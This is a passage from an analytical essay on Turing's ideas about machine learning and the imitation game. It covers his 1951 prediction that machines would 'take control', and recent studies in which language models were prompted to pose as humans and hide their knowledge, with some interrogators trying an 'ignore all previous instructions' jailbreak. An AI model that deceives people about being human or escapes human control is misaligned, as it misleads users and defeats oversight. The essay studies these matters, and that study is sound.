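He also saw that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot, roughly speaking, exceed the number of those signals. Each signal is either a reward or a punishment, so a teacher can use *n* signals to single out one of at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> possibilities, which is 1,024 with ten signals and about a million with twenty.

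Turing imagined a child who has to discover the text of *Casabianca* by playing Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "No". The poem, by Felicia Hemans, is about a boy who dies on a burning ship because his unconscious father never tells him he may leave. It has about 240 words. Suppose the child knows only that each word comes from a list of 4,096 equally likely words. Since 4,096 is 2<sup>12</sup>, the child needs 12 answers for each word and about 2,880 for the whole poem. If the questions are well chosen, about half of the answers are "No", so the child receives about 1,440 blows.

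A child who knows English can guess much of a text from context. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that, for a well-trained language model, the next token (a word or part of a word) carries only about 3 bits of new information. If each word counts as one token, a child who guessed that well would need about 720 answers and would still take 360 blows.

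Both totals hold only if every question halves the remaining possibilities. If the child instead recites the whole poem and the teacher says only whether it was right, each "No" rules out only one version of the text, and the child would never finish.

Turing concluded that the teacher also needs "unemotional" channels of communication. Rewards and punishments can teach the machine to obey orders in some language, perhaps a symbolic one. The teacher can then send orders through these channels, which greatly reduces the number of rewards and punishments needed.

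He considered building a complete system of logic into the child machine to help it use such orders. Its store would hold propositions such as established facts, conjectures and statements made by an authority. Some propositions would be "imperatives", which the machine would carry out automatically once it had classed them as well established. Suppose the teacher says, "Do your homework now." The machine records that the teacher has said this. Its store also contains the statement that everything the teacher says is true. The machine derives the imperative from these two facts and starts the homework.

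Other imperatives would guide the machine's reasoning. The rules of logic permit many moves at each step, and a brilliant reasoner chooses among them better than a "footling" one, even if neither makes an invalid step. One such imperative might be not to use a method when another has proved quicker. The machine could work out some of these imperatives for itself from experience.

### How language models learn

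Developers of present language models also combine a wide channel with a narrow one, but they use the wide one first. They train a model to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text, and only later reward it for doing tasks well. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, puts the text used for leading models at tens of trillions of tokens. One person reading all day, every day, would need more than 50,000 years to read that much. Turing's guess that a machine's education would take about as much work as a child's was therefore far too low for the method that eventually succeeded.

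Reward supplies much less information than text. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and is then rewarded only for a correct answer, the reward carries at most one bit, while the same amount of text at 3 bits per token would supply 30,000. The reward carries a full bit only when the model succeeds about half the time. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average falls to about 0.08 bits, because failures are predictable and add almost no information.

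Yet a little information can produce a large improvement. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) took a language model with about seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, and trained it by setting only 13 new ones. The model initially solved 76 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. Rewards for correct answers raised its score to 91 per cent, while training on worked solutions raised it only to 83 per cent. With 120 new parameters, the scores were 95 and 84 per cent.

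Morris and colleagues attribute the gap to what the information is about. If the model makes *k* attempts at a problem, the rewards give it at most *k* useful bits, which is Turing's limit, but all of them concern whether the answer is right. A worked solution contains far more information, but much of it is about wording that doesn't affect the answer, and the model can't tell which parts matter. They also note that this family of models may have seen similar problems in earlier training, so the rewards may have mostly brought out abilities the model already had.

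### An example that favours the wrong method

Turing thought it wise to include a random element in a learning machine. He described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and he believed random search would probably do better than systematic search. He gave the example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can try 51, then 52, and so on, or draw numbers at random until one works.

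The answer has to be a square, which leaves 64, 81, 100, 121, 144, 169 and 196. Of these, only 81 equals the square of the sum of its digits (8 + 1 = 9, and 9<sup>2</sup> = 81). Counting up from 51 reaches it on the 31st try, and counting down from 199 reaches it on the 119th. Drawing at random from the 149 numbers in the range, with no record of earlier draws, takes 149 tries on average, so the example favours systematic search, the method Turing was arguing against.

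Turing's general argument is better than his example. A systematic search may have to work through an enormous block that contains no solutions. A random search may try the same number twice, but this matters little if there are several solutions. Suppose the solutions were the ten numbers from 190 to 199, out of the 149. Counting up would take 140 tries, and random drawing about 15. If the ten solutions were scattered at random, counting would take about 14 tries on average, and random drawing still about 15. Random search therefore takes few extra tries when there are many solutions, and it avoids the risk of starting in a long block without any. Teaching probably resembles the first case, because similar behaviours tend to fail for the same reason.

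### What the teacher doesn't know

Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. By contrast, someone using a computer for an ordinary calculation tries to have a clear picture of its state at every moment. Turing's fuller reply to Lady Lovelace's objection was that people can give a machine its orders without knowing what the orders will lead to. In a 1951 radio talk, he compared this to planting a seed, which comes up whether or not the gardener understands germination.

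In another talk from about the same time, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), Turing proposed that a "highly competent schoolmaster" educate the machine through a typewriter keyboard and two keys standing for pleasure and pain. The schoolmaster would be forbidden to know the machine's inner workings in detail. The mechanic who built it could return it to an earlier state if he suspected a fault, and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons from there, but he could take no part in the teaching. Turing wanted to prevent the mechanic from cheating by arranging the lessons so that they assembled a machine he had already designed, which Turing thought was almost as bad as hiding a man inside. These rules were meant only for a public demonstration, so the mechanic could do the teaching during the experimental stages.

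He also described how the machine might use its experience. It would keep a list of everything said to it or by it and every move it had made in its games, indexed so that it could find similar situations. When it had to choose, it would look up what it had done before and whether the result was good or bad. At first it might simply take the choice with the most votes in its favour. Later, it could use the same method to improve how it chose. After enough lessons, it would treat signs of the schoolmaster's anger as a warning, and he would no longer need to "apply the cane".

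Turing expected a taught machine to be fallible without coaching because learned processes are never a hundred per cent certain. If they were, he wrote, they could not be unlearnt. (The printed paper has fallibility being "omitted" in a natural way, which is probably a slip.) This is consistent with his remark about deliberate mistakes in arithmetic if the two remarks concern different ways of doing a sum. A machine that adds with the computer's own circuits will get every sum right, so its mistakes have to be deliberate, while one that has learned addition from a teacher, as a child does, will make real mistakes. Turing did not apply this to obedience, but a machine that has learned to obey could presumably unlearn that too.

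Turing also asked whether a machine could have ideas of its own, and compared minds to atomic piles (nuclear reactors). In a pile below the critical size, a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds are "sub-critical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one new idea. At an average of 0.8, for example, the chain would total only five ideas, including the first. A few minds are "super-critical", and one idea may lead them to a whole theory. Animals' minds seemed to him very definitely sub-critical. He asked whether a machine could be made super-critical, but did not answer. He described such comparisons as "recitations tending to produce belief" and did not claim that they were convincing arguments.

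### The talks of 1951

Turing's bibliography in *Mind* lists three chapters of Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), though he never discusses Butler in the paper. In these chapters, called "The Book of the Machines", an Erewhonian author argues that machines are evolving much faster than living things and will one day rule people. His readers are so alarmed that they destroy most of their machinery. Turing had known the novel since his teens. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes his mother, who thought the novel had possibly started him thinking about building an intelligent machine.

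The BBC broadcast Turing's talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* on 15 May 1951. He said that nobody yet knew how to program a computer to behave like a brain, and that the machine would probably need to be at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer. He believed that programming it would be closely related to teaching. Near the end, he considered why people disliked the idea of a thinking machine. It might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people stayed in charge, perhaps by switching the machines off at critical moments, they would "as a species, feel greatly humbled".

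He added that pigs or rats might in theory overtake humanity, but that nobody worries about this because it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was much closer. If it came at all, it would almost certainly come "within the next millennium", which he called "remote but not astronomically remote". Speakers on the subject usually reassured listeners that machines could never imitate some particularly human characteristic, but Turing said he could offer no such comfort.

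Turing went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, which he gave on a Manchester radio programme called *The '51 Society*. He asked his listeners to assume that intelligent machines were possible. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers", since machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect "the machines to take control" at some stage, as they do in Butler's novel. The thousand years in the BBC talk is an outer limit for the danger to arrive, while this talk is about how fast machines would improve once they could think, so the two are consistent.

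Surviving versions of the second script differ slightly on what people would still have to do. In one, people try to keep their intelligence up to the standard set by the machines. In the version Gonçalves quotes, they also try to understand what the machines are trying to say. The sentence about taking control is essentially the same in both.

### Warning or satire?

Scholars disagree about how seriously to take these passages. Copeland called them "comic-strip stuff" in 2004. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot read them as "gentle mockery" of people who panic about machines, though with a serious edge. Gonçalves argues that they are satire aimed specifically at intellectuals who think their own work is too elevated for a machine.

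In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947, Turing divided the people who would work with a new computer into "masters", who plan its programs, and "servants", who feed it cards. He predicted that the machine would eventually take over the work of both. He saw a real danger that the masters would resist by surrounding their work with mystery and making excuses in "well chosen gibberish". In his 1948 report, he wrote that intellectual people have more to lose than others from a rival in intellectual power. In his 1951 talk "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", he said he expected great opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, and then said that machines would take control.

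Turing was plainly making fun of such people, but he could mock their fear of a prediction and still mean the prediction seriously. Gonçalves himself thinks Turing believed such machines were possible. In the BBC talk, Turing also said that people would feel humbled "as a species", which covers more than professors. His comparison with pigs and rats is funny, but it makes the serious point that machines might overtake people much sooner than those animals would.

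Gonçalves goes further and suggests that Turing hoped his machines would spread power more evenly, because individuals would educate them instead of states or large companies. The evidence is thin. Newman remembered Turing imagining proud owners who repeat the funny things their machines have said, as parents repeat what their little boy has said, but Turing never said that the machines would make society more equal.

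The two talks read more naturally as serious predictions, delivered with jokes. They are warnings only in a weak sense, because Turing did not advise anyone to stop or slow down, and he offered no method of controlling machines more intelligent than people. He mentioned turning off the power but did not explain how people would keep the ability to do so. In the heretical talk, he suggested influencing a machine's development by fixing some of its random choices. If an experimenter fixed ten yes-or-no choices, about one unaided machine in 1,024 would make the same ten by chance and might develop as far. This could help someone raise a more capable machine, but it would not keep that machine obedient. Butler's Erewhonians destroyed their machines, a remedy Turing did not recommend.

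## How the test was read and run, 1950 to 2026

Turing never said exactly what a machine would prove by doing well in the imitation game, and his readers have given different answers. Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, treats the test as an attempt to define intelligence, so that being intelligent means passing it. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with Turing's admission that a thinking machine might fail.

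A more modest view is that passing the test is good evidence of intelligence but can mislead, as a high exam mark can. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* treats the test as one piece of evidence among many, and accepts that machines have now passed it as Turing first conceived it.

In his 1948 report, under the heading "Intelligence as an Emotional Concept", Turing wrote that whether we regard a thing as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. One person may consider a machine intelligent while another, who has found out its rules, does not. Turing may only have been describing how people come to use the word. If he meant this as a theory of what intelligence is, it implies that a machine could lose its intelligence because somebody read its program.

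Gonçalves reads the imitation game as a thought experiment meant to illustrate the power of digital computers, rather than as a laboratory procedure. He notes that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, never considered staging it. But Turing wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century "and then doing the experiment described". Gonçalves takes this to mean building a learning machine that could play such a game. This reading seems strained, because Turing's forecast specifies an average interrogator and five minutes of questioning, details that matter only if people play the game. Turing could have used the game as a thought experiment in 1950 and still expected someone to run it later.

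### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block made the best-known argument that good conversation is not enough to show intelligence. McCarthy had mentioned the idea in 1956, but Block worked it out in detail.

A test lasts for a fixed time, say an hour, so there are only finitely many conversations that anyone could type during it. Suppose that a team of people writes a sensible reply to everything the interrogator could say at every point, and stores all the resulting conversations in a machine. When the interrogator types his first message, the machine finds a stored conversation that opens with it and sends the reply that follows. When he types again, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three messages so far and sends the fourth. The machine converses as well as the people who wrote the replies,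 but it only searches a list. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how something produces its answers as well as on what they are.

Block's machine only has to be conceivable to count against a *definition* of intelligence, so his argument holds even though nobody could build the table. If the interrogator could choose among a million messages at each of ten turns, the table would need 10<sup>60</sup> entries, and the Earth contains only about 10<sup>50</sup> atoms. The argument is much weaker against the view that passing the test is evidence of intelligence. A real machine that passes can't have stored every conversation in advance, so it must have some way of answering questions that nobody foresaw.

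### ELIZA, Loebner and Goostman

The first famous conversational program, Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA (1966), was much simpler than Block's imaginary one. It imitated a psychotherapist by following written rules, often turning the user's statement into a question. Some users attributed human qualities to it anyway, a tendency now called the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum described his experiment as a "striking form of Turing's test". Gonçalves objects that Weizenbaum was asking how little machinery it takes to give the impression of conversing like a person, rather than Turing's question of whether a machine could learn enough to do so.

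In 1991 the businessman Hugh Loebner started an annual prize for chatbots. At first, each judge talked to one witness at a time, on a single topic the witness had chosen, and ranked the witnesses by how human they seemed. A program called PC Therapist won the first three contests. The organisers later offered $25,000 for a program that could convince half the jury, and in 2004 they adopted the three-party test. Nobody had won the $25,000 when the contests stopped after 2019. *The easy intelligence tests that AI chatbots fail* (Biever, 2023) reports that Loebner had died and the money had run out.

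The University of Reading announced in 2014 that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, because it had fooled more than 30 per cent of the judges in five-minute conversations. Copeland objected that the organisers had mistaken Turing's forecast for a pass mark. He also thought the judges had made allowances for the chatbot's character, a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. This is a serious problem, since people don't expect a boy writing in a foreign language to know much or express himself well.

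### Did the test harm AI?

Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford thought the whole aim was wrong. In a 1995 conference talk, "The Turing Test Considered Harmful", they argued that a program could succeed only if it would "cleverly lie, cheat, and dissemble", a phrase that *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) quotes with approval. They wanted researchers to build systems that amplify human abilities instead. They also thought the test was circular, because it measures human conversational competence, whose only definition is the ability to pass the test.

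In his 2025 reply, Gonçalves argues that Hayes and Ford were really criticising the Loebner contests, then at their height, and interpreted Turing's paper in light of them. Minsky also despised the contests, and in 1995 he urged Loebner to "revoke his stupid prize". Gonçalves also doubts that anyone can cleanly separate tools that amplify workers from tools that replace them. His example is the knitting frame. It still needed an operator, and one could say it amplified him, but his extra output put several other craftsmen out of work.

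Gonçalves is right that AI developed without anyone trying very hard to pass the test, so it can hardly have diverted the field for long. His answer to the charge of deception is less convincing, since Turing did propose that the machine make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. Some of Hayes and Ford's complaint also still applies now that the contests have ended. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, describes a *Science* article arguing that the test's focus on human-like intelligence still influences debates about artificial general intelligence, years after researchers gave it up as a benchmark.

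### Language models as witnesses

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had already run two-party tests of language models, in which interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54 per cent of conversations. But an interrogator who meets one witness at a time can call nearly everyone human. In a three-party test, the interrogator has to reject one of the two witnesses and can compare the machine with a real person rather than an imagined one.

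*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports an experiment with 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes. Participants took turns as interrogator and witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, one connected to another participant and the other to a machine, and could send messages of up to 300 characters. The software delayed the machine's replies so that their speed would not give it away. A typical conversation contained only eight messages.

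All the language models received a prompt telling them that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. It also supplied recent news and other facts that the participants would know. The persona prompt added a character, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. These were the win rates, in per cent:

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | All games |
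|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

A win rate of 50 per cent could mean that interrogators can't tell the machine from a person, but interrogators who paid no attention would produce the same figure. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a program from 1966, to check for this. Interrogators picked the human over ELIZA in 77 per cent of games, so most of them were trying. Some who took ELIZA for the human said an AI would not be so rude. They seem to have been comparing the witnesses with the polite chatbots they knew, which may be why GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA.

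With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 beat the human witnesses significantly more than half the time in both groups. LLaMa did so only among the Prolific workers, and its win rate among the undergraduates did not differ significantly from 50%.

Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each, because five minutes is short. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and LLaMa 56 per cent, against 17 per cent for ELIZA. All the interrogators came from Prolific. In the five-minute games with Prolific interrogators, LLaMa had won 65 per cent and ELIZA 27 per cent. The extra time may have helped the interrogators a little, but they still couldn't reliably pick out the language models.

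### What the interrogators asked

Turing's sample questions were about a sonnet, a sum and a chess ending. In the five-minute games, interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games, asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The undergraduates asked more questions about logic and mathematics than the Prolific workers, but they also did better with almost every other kind of question, perhaps because they shared a campus and its slang with the human witnesses.

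Interrogators were most often right when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few did either, and those who did may just have been better interrogators. Questions about human experiences were among the least useful, probably because the models' training text is full of descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

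Interrogators explaining their verdicts most often mentioned the witness's style of writing. One of the more reliable reasons for choosing a witness as the human was that it didn't know something any AI should know. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Bergen says that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, not by showing how much they knew. A language model has to hide its knowledge of almost everything, not just the skill at arithmetic that Turing expected a machine to hide.

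Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence directly. More exactly, it measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human and differs from their idea of a machine, which is why a machine can seem more human than real people. The human witnesses were being themselves, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also played a slangy 19-year-old.

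Jones and Bergen deny that simple tricks can explain the result, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person in every game it wins. That argument does not fully support their claim. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability with either prompt, yet its win rate doubled when the prompt gave it a character to play, so the whole improvement came from its manner. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, had already noticed that one of Jones and Bergen's earlier persona prompts closely resembled Eugene Goostman. But manner alone was not enough, because the persona-prompted models also had to answer whatever the interrogators thought of, for up to 15 minutes, which ELIZA could not do.

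### Why other experiments disagree

Temtsin and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with an older model, GPT-4-Turbo. In addition to their New Zealand games with a man and a woman, they ran 37 games with the model and a human, also without a time limit. Interrogators identified the machine in 36 of them. Temtsin and colleagues attribute the success of language models in other tests to the five-minute limit, and note that only 4 of their own 74 games finished within five minutes.

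Time is unlikely to be the main reason. Temtsin and colleagues found no significant link between the length of a game and the interrogator's accuracy, and their games with the machine averaged 14 minutes, slightly less than Jones and Bergen's longer games. The model and its prompt are better explanations. GPT-4-Turbo had instructions to write formally but make frequent grammatical errors, an unusual combination for a student chatting. Jones and Bergen also cite earlier three-party tests in which interrogators identified older models as machines more than 90 per cent of the time.

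How people judge a machine also matters. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, collected 72,191 verdicts from 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. In most of these tests, the judge saw one finished item, such as an image caption, a word association or a conversation transcript, and, without questioning a witness, said whether a human or a machine had produced it. Human judges correctly identified the machine's part in conversations 47 per cent of the time and the human's part 66 per cent of the time. The average of the two is 57 per cent, where 50 would be chance.

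Zhang and colleagues also ran a live version, in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo and then had to say which was which. The judges were right every time. They could choose awkward topics, and some of the model's refusals identified it as an AI program. With a newer model, LLaMA-3-70B, whose safeguards had been disabled, the judges began to make mistakes, but fewer as the conversations grew longer. These results support Turing's decision to give the interrogator an active part, and they mean that the many passive verdicts are weak evidence about his game.

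Software can be a better judge than people. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on captions labelled as human or machine, and it recognised 83 per cent of the machine captions, compared with 46 per cent for human judges. Chatbots without such training may do much worse. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a study in which seven chatbots acting as judges identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, 33 AI experts recognised machine answers more accurately than other people did. Jones and Bergen found no effect of expertise, but they asked ordinary participants how much they knew about language models rather than recruiting experts.

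### How Turing's forecasts turned out

Turing's 70 per cent forecast for 2000 means that a program would win at least 30 per cent of its games. No program could do this in 2000. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa now do so easily with a persona prompt. Without one, their combined win rates were 36 and 38 per cent, above Turing's threshold but below 50 per cent. Among the undergraduates, their win rates were 28 and 26 per cent, below the threshold. These samples are small. GPT-4.5, for example, played 141 games without a persona, so its true win rate could be anywhere from about 28 to 44 per cent.

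The threshold is also quite low. ELIZA won 27 per cent of its five-minute games with the Prolific workers, so a machine can come close to Turing's figure with hardly any ability to converse.

Turing's criterion is more demanding, since interrogators in the New Zealand man-woman games were wrong 57 per cent of the time. With a persona prompt, GPT-4.5 (73 per cent) and GPT-5 (59 per cent) exceed this, and LLaMa (56 per cent) falls just short. The comparison is rough because the participants and time limits differed, and a proper test would have the same people play both games. Still, these models roughly meet Turing's criterion, so his forecast of 2000 was too early and his 1952 estimate of a century or more was too long.

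Turing's storage estimate was much further off. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each take up about 6.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, some 6,500 times the 10<sup>9</sup> that Turing allowed. Jones and Bergen were not looking for the smallest model that could pass, so a much smaller model may also be able to pass. Even so, LLaMa is far too small to be Block's machine, because its parameters could not hold even one bit for each of 10<sup>60</sup> conversations.

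Turing also forecast that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. People do now speak this way. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, for example, called their 2026 paper on training language models "Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters", with no quotation marks around "reason". But others still object. In the same year, *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* insisted that software does not "reason" or "decide" in a human sense, and criticised an expert group advising the European Commission for writing as if it did. Temtsin and colleagues likewise dismissed both hopes and fears about "thinking machines" as unwarranted. Anyone who says in 2026 that a machine thinks can still expect to be contradicted, so the forecast has not come true, a quarter of a century after the date Turing gave. Only an opinion poll could show how many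 educated people would take each side.
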